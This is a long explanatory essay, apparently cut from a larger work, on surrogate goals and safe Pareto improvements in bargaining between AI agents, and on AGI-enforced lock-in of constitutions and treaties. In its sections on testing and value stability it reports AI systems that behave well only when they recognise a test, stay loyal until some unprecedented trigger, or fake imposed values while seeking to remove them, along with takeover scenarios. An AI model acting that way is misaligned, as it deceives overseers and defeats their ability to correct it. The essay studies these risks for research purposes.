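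Alice must also know about the token and believe that the agent cares about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is fake and the agent will ignore every threat against the token. Her expected gain from threatening the token falls to about $46, so she would rather threaten the money, which gives her an expected $100. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests compensating the threatener for this risk. If destroying the token cost Alice only $400 and the agent still gave in 40% of the time, she would expect $104 even with her doubts, and would threaten the token instead.

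Making Bob's agent less willing to pay when the threatener targets the money is another way to encourage her to target the token instead. But if she threatens the money anyway, perhaps through incompetence, the agent will respond to a real threat differently from how Bob wanted.

Making token threats cheap to carry out can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. If carrying out a threat costs Alice $400 instead of $500, the share of refusals needed to make her extortion unprofitable rises from 67% to 71%. At $10, it rises to 99%. At $500, Alice would leave alone a target whose agent refuses 70% of the time. At $10, she would gain $293 on average by threatening that target, who would lose an average of $300 instead of nothing. Legal risk and conscience also deter threats, but someone who would never destroy another person's savings might be willing to delete a worthless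 token, especially if deleting it is legal.

If the agent gives in more readily to token threats, Bob loses more to ransoms. If it gave in 70% of the time, he would lose $700 per threat. This is still far below $6,400, but Alice would make $553 per threat, and other extortionists would have a reason to make threats too.

Bob must also make sure that the agent cares about the token only when someone threatens it. An agent that always valued the token at $10,000 would spend up to $10,000 of Bob's money to save it from a flood.

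### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the formal definition. Several players each leave a decision to a delegate, such as a committee or an AI system. Call the original game Γ, and write Π(Γ) for the outcome when the delegates play it as best they can. The players can instead tell their delegates to play a modified game, Γˢ, which has fewer options and may reward the delegates for different things. Let u stand for the original players' payoffs, by their own values. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

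u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player.

It is a strict improvement if at least one player also has some chance of doing better.

The words "with certainty" distinguish a safe Pareto improvement from an ordinary compromise. Two drivers in a game of chicken could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve, neither will see the toss as an improvement. A safe Pareto improvement has to leave both drivers at least as well off, whichever of them is right.

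In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert or give it up, and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

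The countries can avoid the war by telling their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Choices | Result with armies | Result without armies | What the commissions aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
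| Both give it up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act on the same numbers as in the armed version, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, their countries now get 1 each instead of −3. In every other case the result is unchanged, and nobody has to predict which case will occur.

Each country has to make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise Aliceland could promise to disarm, raise an army anyway and collect 5.

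The result depends on two assumptions about the delegates. They never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions are reasonable for committees paid according to the right-hand column, but less safe for an AI system that knows the war is imaginary and may bargain more boldly because of it.

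Sometimes one side can make the improvement alone. In another example, two players each have a robot, and the robots share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both robots down. The first player can forbid its robot to steal and have it choose between projects as if the theft and the guarding were still going on. The second robot can then stop guarding without changing how the two robots choose their projects.

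*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the definition to an outsider who decides which game other people will play. Someone drafting a treaty could use it to show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how the parties would behave under either.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has an army, but it can't easily see what Aliceland's commission really wants. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies improvements based on promises that others can check only after the players have acted. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, develop one type, called a token game. Two players each write down a move, then reveal their moves at the same time. These moves have no effect of their own, but the players have promised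 to take particular actions in the real game depending on what they both wrote.

In a version of chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that both will then swerve whatever they wrote. But if writing "dare" had no bad consequences, both would always write it, and nobody could tell from the papers how they would have played. A driver who expected the other to back down would then refuse the agreement. So if both write "dare", each must still end up with −9, even without a crash.

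Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling that loss to an outsider. The drivers promise that if both write "dare", they will swerve, collect their 3 each, and pay 12 each to whoever holds a certain security. Each driver ends up with −9 and the holder gets 24. If they write anything else, the holder gets nothing. Suppose a buyer expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, as in the game's balanced equilibrium. The security is then worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds, and the drivers can sell it beforehand for that price and share the money. This raises their combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. The buyer must have no way to influence the drivers, and the drivers mustn't learn the price before they write, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks they are to both write "dare".

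The scheme works like insurance in reverse, because the drivers receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out if things go badly. It also assumes that money can make up for what is at stake, which is hard to believe in the case of a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of seven sizes. Letting players pay each other made token games much more useful, but also made it harder for them to agree on which improvement to adopt. In one of their examples, the improvement raises one player's payoff after a clash from −9 to −6, while the other player's stays at −9 and doesn't rise in any other outcome. The second player has no reason to object, but may well hold out for a better offer.

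Promises of this type can work without anyone reading an AI system's goals, but only if the other side can still punish a broken promise after discovering it. If A writes "yield" and then wrecks B's grid, B will notice, but by then it may be too weak to punish A.

### Demands that avoid a collision

Both sides in a commitment race may lock in a demand before learning of the other's. A natural remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each side demands 60% of the total but backs down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But if A knows B will back down, A can safely demand more. B foresees this and keeps its demand unconditional.

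Renegotiation avoids this by leaving the demands unchanged and changing only what happens when they clash. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems disagree about what values to give a successor. One demands a half share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. Each could add a clause saying that if the other has the same clause and their demands clash, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but much less destructively. They could also agree to simulate a war and accept the result. DiGiovanni compares such arrangements to single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

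Making conflict less harmful can make both sides more aggressive. In the earlier split of 100, with the device that works 80% of the time, B held back and accepted an expected 26 if it knew that A would try to commit. Now suppose an arrangement gives each side 20 instead of nothing after a clash. B can then expect 30.8 if it also tries to commit, so it does. A's expected payoff falls from 74 to 30.8, and their combined payoff falls from 100 to 61.6. A will reject the arrangement if it foresees this.

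A therefore needs to know that B's demand doesn't depend on whether A takes part. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. He also discusses a stricter condition, under which B must make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. For example, B might demand 60% whether or not A takes part, but only because it expects A to take part. If it would have demanded 50% had it known that A would refuse, B meets the looser condition but not the stricter one. The difference could matter if governments spend years developing more aggressive AI systems because they assume that conflicts will be harmless.

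In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) use programs that read each other's code to study when each side would choose to take part. They find conditions under which both sides will adopt the same improvement, and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. In the split of 100, each side would then get at least 20 after a clash.

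The conditions are demanding. The two sides must commit independently, and each must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Each must also believe that a rival who rejects the arrangement won't bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni now thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs changing, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so leaves the other side with little to lose by demanding more. He also reports unpublished work, which still needs checking, suggesting that the main argument may not depend on independent commitments.

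### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal in ordinary situations described in words. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they then corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money, which would do the owner no harm. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

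The surrogate goal was to prevent money from being burned. Success meant that a model gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before the change. The researchers compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and showed how to recognise a surrogate threat;
- a three-step procedure that detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and had the model respond to the rewritten version in a separate conversation;
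- the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the desired responses.

The three-step procedure generates the final response in a separate step because a model might be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless. If the detection and rewriting are perfect, the model will respond just as it would to a real threat.

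The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far behind current ones. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured the squared difference between the two rates of giving in. Fine-tuning, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, came closest to the target. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so it produced usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

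A further 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models had become more likely to act to prevent money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. The table gives the approximate change in that likelihood.

| Method | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
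| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. On balance, the researchers favour the three-step procedure.

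The researchers also had to work to get sensible behaviour from the models before adding the surrogate goal. In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers wrote more elaborate prompts to correct both problems, so their prompting partly created the behaviour they were trying to preserve.

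These results suggest that developers could build surrogate goals into an AI agent without making it worse at other tasks. They don't show that threats would move to the surrogate, because the experiment had no threatener who could choose what to threaten. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might respond to false rumours with an advertising campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

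### How early decisions could rule these improvements out

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, is mainly about keeping safe Pareto improvements available. He expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. An early AI system, or the people in charge of it, could make a crude commitment that rules out these improvements.

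A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal, so the system can't adopt one in later conflicts. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot possibly consult people. The exception would need very careful wording, because a system could try to use it to change its values for other reasons.

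An agent may also demand too much if it sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, because it may expect future threats to fall on something it doesn't yet care about. Its rivals then have less reason to cooperate with the surrogate goal. Adopting the goal first gives the agent something to lose when it decides how much to demand. DiGiovanni treats this concern about order as plausible but not established, and it depends partly on whether the stricter condition on demands is necessary.

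Habits of reasoning could do similar damage without any formal commitment. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand why a rival would accept an improvement, or are too confident about questions that experts still dispute. It will begin with conversations, then use more realistic negotiations. DiGiovanni's impression so far is that the models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with plenty of background material.

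In a discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work out these improvements themselves, and what tests of present models could reveal about such systems. DiGiovanni replied that an early mistake might rule out the improvements before powerful systems exist, and that AI safety researchers commonly study current models to prepare for dangerous ones. His first reply is sound, since even a very capable successor can't undo a commitment that its predecessor made irrevocable. But the agenda includes no estimate of how often this would happen, and its main example requires a war that wipes out humanity. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that interventions could backfire, such as by delaying commitments that would have made these improvements possible.

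### Whether a threatener would go along

Bob has the same reason to help with verification as anyone making a promise, and he can afford to pay for Alice to inspect his agent because he saves an average of $6,000 per threat. Alice wouldn't pay for the inspection herself, because she gains only $6 by switching. The three-step procedure may be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model because its steps are separate and readable, though Alice would still have to confirm that Bob's agent really uses it. But an inspection could also show her how often the agent gives in and what else Bob cares about. If she learns that the agent gives in more often than she thought, she may threaten Bob more.

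Some threateners would have little reason to switch even if they trusted the agent completely. A kidnapper who wants revenge gets nothing from destroying a token. Someone who carries out threats to frighten other victims may frighten nobody by deleting tokens, unless those victims have surrogate goals too. If A and B are military rivals, wrecking B's power grid uses up some of A's resources but also weakens B, which offsets part of A's loss. B would have to offer a surrogate that A could attack at the same low net loss.

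Bob still pays the ransoms, and his scheme may harm other people. The police may take less interest in threats against worthless tokens. If extortion then becomes more common, people without surrogate goals will suffer some of the real damage. Laws against extortion could reduce this problem by punishing the demand itself, whatever the target of the threat.

No police force has authority over A and B, so they have less of this protection to lose. In the earlier example, B loses 2 if it hands over the province and 10 if it loses the grid. If A is certain to make the threat and B gives in to it half the time, B loses 6 on average. A surrogate that A accepted would reduce this to 1, because B would lose only when it handed over the province.

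## How AI could make a choice last indefinitely

Surrogate goals deal with coercion, but the treaty between A and B could also become permanent, because its machines would keep enforcing it after both peoples had come to regret it. How long they could do so depends on whether AI removes what has usually ended political arrangements.

### Why past arrangements ended

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, suggests that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most of them lose power in some other way first.

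Founders can leave written instructions, but they can't control how later generations read them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough of their views to settle it.

Regimes also fall to revolts, because the army joins in or stands aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat it. Others fall to foreign powers, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years and the Aztec empire did after about a century, when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also force a change without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology can shift people's values too, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

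### How long national constitutions last

Constitutions are a well-documented attempt to bind later governments. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitution adopted by independent states since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18 and only 19% remain at age 50.

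| Region | Average lifespan |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | 32 years |
| Asia | 19 years |
| Latin America | 12.4 years |
| Africa | 10.2 years |

Estimates of how long constitutions last vary somewhat with the method and the countries included. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found an average of 43 years across 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. In the data of Elkins and colleagues, the average fell from 21 years in the period up to the First World War to 12 years since.

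Constitutions and regimes can last for different lengths of time. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but according to this paper its government stayed authoritarian throughout. Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution.

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. Courts have no army to stop such a leader. Citizens and officials can stop him if enough of them resist together, but each has reason to give in if the others might not resist.

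Constitutions that are easy to amend last much longer. In the paper's statistical model, a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching its fiftieth year, compared with 13% for one that is fairly hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton later used ease of amendment to explain the survival of Norway's constitution, which turned 200 in 2014. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they found that only 14 of 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100 years.

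Easy amendment helps a constitution last by letting its contents change. South Korea, for example, has repeatedly rewritten its whole constitution through amendments. AI might let a constitution last unchanged, because enforcing it would no longer depend on ambitious leaders or on citizens acting together.

### Storing values and copying them without error

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible for a choice to last indefinitely. They start with how founders could record what they want. A written text covers only the cases its authors thought of, whereas an AI system could spend years discussing unusual cases with the founders and learning why they wanted each rule. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, the founders could also store copies of their own minds. Either kind of system could then judge cases that nobody had foreseen. The founders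 could record almost any goal this way, such as banning certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic, or honouring a particular religion.

The next step is to keep the record intact. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of damage in a year, a much higher rate than for real hardware, and the institution repairs damaged copies at the end of each year by majority vote among all the copies. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. Each added pair makes an error far less likely, so much stronger protection takes only a few more copies.

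The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. But a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep other copies far away. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then destroy the record.

### Checking against the original

An AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning might change its values. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AGI. In that case, a perfect copy of the founders' values would not guarantee that the systems doing the daily work still had them.

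*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution restart the original system whenever it faces an important or unfamiliar decision. The restarted system has had no time to drift, but it needs a summary of what has happened since, which could influence its answer. So the institution would start many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was safe but not ideal.

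AI systems with routine jobs could be reset periodically to a well-tested state. Systems that do work such as research need long experience, so copies that had spent less time on the subject would supervise them and approve each new design.

The institution would also test its AI systems in simulated crises. A system might behave well only because it recognises the test, but the paper argues that the testers would be at least as capable as the system and would notice whatever gave the test away. This argument is weaker if the institution keeps building more capable systems. Testers also can't create some situations. For example, a system might stay loyal until it sees the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. To catch this, the testers would need to read its internal computations or watch it closely whenever something unprecedented happened.

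All this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. It remains unsolved, but the founders of such an institution would need to solve only an easier version. They would have to align only human-level AI, and it could be slow and expensive if the institution had the power to ban competing systems. If nobody solves even that version, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems with other goals to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would probably not continue either.

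### An institution that nobody can overthrow

If an institution already dominated the world militarily and economically, and loyal AI systems did all its essential work, a strike or mutiny couldn't bring it down. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so by 2032 the annual cost might be between $300 and $15,000. Lighter surveillance would probably be enough if it stopped people from building very destructive weapons or rival armies, or from settling space without permission.

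Natural disasters are a minor threat by comparison. Toby Ord estimates that the risk of one permanently destroying civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century, which implies an average wait of about a million years. AI systems should be hardier than people, since they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

### Feasible is not the same as likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be technically possible. It describes the arguments about storing information and resisting attack as solid, but expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, since a government afraid of drift could halt progress in technology and philosophy. Leaving aside alien civilisations, it puts the chance that a society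 could remain stable for a trillion years at more than half.

The paper only briefly discusses whether anyone would do this. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not change if they changed their minds. Most people might also come to want much the same things after enough thought, so it would matter less who had built it.

However, some dictators have wanted lasting influence, and a very rich society could devote many resources to staying stable. Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and a more than 99% chance within five thousand. The yearly chance could change, but the paper argues that if it fell to almost zero and stayed there, that would itself suggest that some feature of society had already stabilised.

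### A constitution enforced by AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill turns the argument into a concrete plan in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop people from building disloyal robots, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
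3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the enforcing systems have kept their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. A president like Vargas could declare this constitution void, but no soldier or police officer would act on the declaration. Voters might still be able to amend it, if the founders had allowed for that.

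A country that didn't dominate the world could do the same within its borders. The result would last if that country later became dominant, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer it. MacAskill thinks settling space might give defenders this advantage, in which case the first groups to claim other star systems could keep them for good.

He also describes ways a regime could last without such a constitution. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A later dictator might design a population that sincerely supported the regime, and would then not need to spy on it.

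### Treaties without an exit

Two countries could use the same plan to enforce a treaty. In MacAskill's version, each would need to verify that all the military and police AI systems and robots in both countries had the treaty as their goal. Nobody can do this yet. If one country kept a secret robot army outside the arrangement, the other would have no protection. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses of war.

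Two governments can normally end a treaty by mutual agreement. If A and B had set up this one with no way to end it, even their own police would keep enforcing it after both governments had agreed to stop.

The treaty would also have to survive each new generation of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this problem when asking how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use AI to trample on them. A system that keeps the promise might still help to build a successor that doesn't. Each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. But if each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it survived would fall to about half after 69 handovers. Comparing every new system with the stored original, as well as with its predecessor, would stop small changes from adding up. However, an early system may be unable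 to judge a far more capable one.

*Demonstrating Restraint* also points out that developers usually want to be able to correct an AI system's goals to guard against accidents, and that this method would deliberately remove that ability.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers use a short period of secure power to obtain the means for a longer one. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. During that time, they find a way to secure the next 20 years, and during those 20 years, a way to secure the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, the first ten add up to 10,230 years.

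The risk of losing power has to fall quickly for this to work. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, their chance of keeping it for ten periods is only about 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, their chance of keeping power never falls below about 81%, however many periods follow. Past dynasties also used their power to secure more power, but they could not keep reducing the risk. MacAskill's argument depends on AI making that possible.

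The arrangement can also become more entrenched over time. A group might first secure its hold on office and fix particular laws only later. MacAskill (2025) remarks in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that this could happen without a grand plan. The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone can build an institution that lasts forever, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass it.

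Fast technical change would give rulers the means and a motive to stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress could well follow within a decade. New weapons and ideologies would appear in quick succession, and a government might introduce mass surveillance just to get through those years safely. It would then have much of the equipment it needed to stay in power. Longer lifespans would also give leaders a selfish reason to stay.

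### The estimate that a third of the variance will go

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose, for example, that the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is then 2,500. If events this century shifted the odds to 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance would fall to about 1,660, a drop of roughly a third. So on his view much about the future would still be open in 2100, but a well-informed observer could predict much better than now how it would turn out.

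He attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as AGI-enforced institutions, concentrated power and the settlement of space. The figure is his judgement rather than the output of a model, but he gives some of the beliefs behind it. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI, begins within ten years at over one in three. Someone who accepted those numbers would still have to judge how many rulers would try to make their power permanent, how many would succeed, and how different the results would be.

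### Whether the values would hold

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it and it tends to stop working properly. He sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

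Resetting systems and consulting the original are meant to work even without such a separation. Firms and nations have never been able to do either, so their history is weaker evidence than it seems. But nobody has run an institution this way, and the more often it reset its systems, the less those systems could learn from experience.

*Against Coercion* (2026) objects that a highly advanced AI system would not keep values that people had forced on it, but would pretend to hold them while looking for a way to remove them. On this view, the system must come to share any values that are to last, including respect for the freedom of others. This is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, but if it is right, the early steps of the plan would fail. The later checks might not reveal the failure, because the stored original would also be pretending.

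Even a loyal system could misapply its instructions once the world had changed. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A rule about "citizens" or "weapons" might become just as hard to apply if society came to include digital minds. It can be impossible to tell whether a new interpretation of a rule is drift or a sensible response to new facts. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests some signs of drift. One is that the original system, given a fair summary of the new interpretation, is sure that it breaks a rule the system never wanted broken.

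A constitution could become outdated even if it were interpreted correctly. *Living constitutions* (2026), which discusses the written principles that developers use to train AI models, warns that an overly rigid document will eventually misrepresent the society it speaks for. This makes an unchanging constitution less attractive, but a government with enough power could keep it anyway. It could even halt progress to keep the constitution from becoming outdated, though if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

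### Whether rivals would interfere

Hanson's other main objection is that one power may never come to dominate. He thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system to become more capable than all of humanity very quickly, which he finds unlikely. MacAskill's later work relies less on a single system and argues that during an intelligence explosion, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else. That is plausible if progress keeps speeding up and rivals can't copy it, but neither is certain.

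A reader of the Forethought summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with different values competed. Natural selection might then favour whichever values helped an institution to win, whatever its founders had intended. One answer is that if AI systems are equally good at gathering resources and fighting whatever their final goals, differences in values would give no side much advantage. Another is MacAskill's point that if attackers nearly always lose, each institution can keep its territory and its values. If attack remains practical, the objection still holds, and a treaty between A and B could end as past arrangements did, with a third power conquering them both.

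Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that this could end a lock-in. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

### Whether long-run effects wash out

A more general objection is that the effects of present choices fade, or become impossible to predict, long before they matter on this scale. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) examines a version of this objection with simple models. In the account by Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, people try to make it more likely that the world is in some lasting state, but outside events can reset that state. A change lasts about 100 years on average if the chance of a reset is 1% each year, and about a million years if the chance is one in a million.

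Almost no political arrangement has lasted, which suggests a high rate of resets. MacAskill replies that past upheaval is a poor guide if its causes are about to disappear. The rate could fall sharply if rulers stop dying, armies stop rebelling and there is little left to invent, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

He also argues that the objection applies to more than its supporters accept. Many of them make an exception for human extinction, because an empty universe would stay empty. But he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation on Earth eventually, and that there is about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation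 too, so calling it a long-run disaster means judging that human rule would turn out better. He argues that someone willing to make that judgement can't dismiss a similar comparison between a world led by the United States and one led by China.

This reply gives more support to the claim that effects can last a long time than to the claim that anyone can predict their value. An AGI-enforced treaty might last for a million years, but its drafters might still be unable to say whether it would do more good than harm over that time.

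## Why binding decisions made early may be mistakes

A and B may want a treaty that nobody can cancel because it would end their fear of each other. The usual argument against signing one has three premises:

1. The values and beliefs that people hold now probably contain serious errors.
2. Given time to reflect, people would find some of these errors.
3. An irrevocable commitment stops them from correcting what they find.

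If all three are true, the treaty may well go on enforcing a serious mistake after everyone has recognised it. A and B then have a reason to wait or to leave themselves a way out, though they have to weigh it against the deals they would lose by waiting.

### Whether present values contain serious errors

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to killing or slavery than to an insult) that happens on a large scale and for which much of society shares responsibility.

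Williams first argues from history. Nearly every past society oppressed people for bad reasons, and many of the oppressors sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that his own generation is the first to get everything right. The first generation to do so would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

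Past societies contradicted each other on moral questions. If those questions have right answers, most of these societies must have been wrong about something important, whether or not modern values are correct. This is a reply to the objection that he is judging the past by modern values, which may themselves be wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* raises a similar concern about moral progress, which is that history was bound to look like progress to the people whose values it produced.

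His second argument is that a society could be wrong about many things, including abortion, prisons, the treatment of animals, global poverty and what it owes to future people. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent questions, someone is 95% sure that society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making none is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

That figure depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. If no two of them could occur together, their probabilities would add up to 75%, leaving a 25% chance of being right about everything. Some do exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if all 15 judgements depended on a single assumption, and were all right or all wrong together, the chance of being right would stay at 95%. Williams thinks that a full list would have far more than 15 items and that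 some mistakes are more than 5% likely, so he considers 46% too optimistic.

Williams writes for moral realists, who think that a whole society can be wrong about right and wrong. Someone who rejects moral realism can still accept much of the first premise, because many mistakes are about facts. For example, A and B's ban on medical research turned out to be a mistake by their own standards when the research proved harmless.

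### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period for humanity to find such errors before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. It would begin once people had made extinction and similar disasters very unlikely. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages from two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described the idea. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, that is proportionally the same as seven hours in an 80-year life. AI systems could supply arguments and even new kinds of experience, but people would make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell an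 AI system to work out what is right and then do it.

Ord's version is less demanding. People would only need to be confident enough about the broad shape of a good future before each step that might fix a large part of it. They would not have to finish moral philosophy before doing anything else. Most of life would carry on as usual, and he compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries.

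### Whether anyone could carry it out

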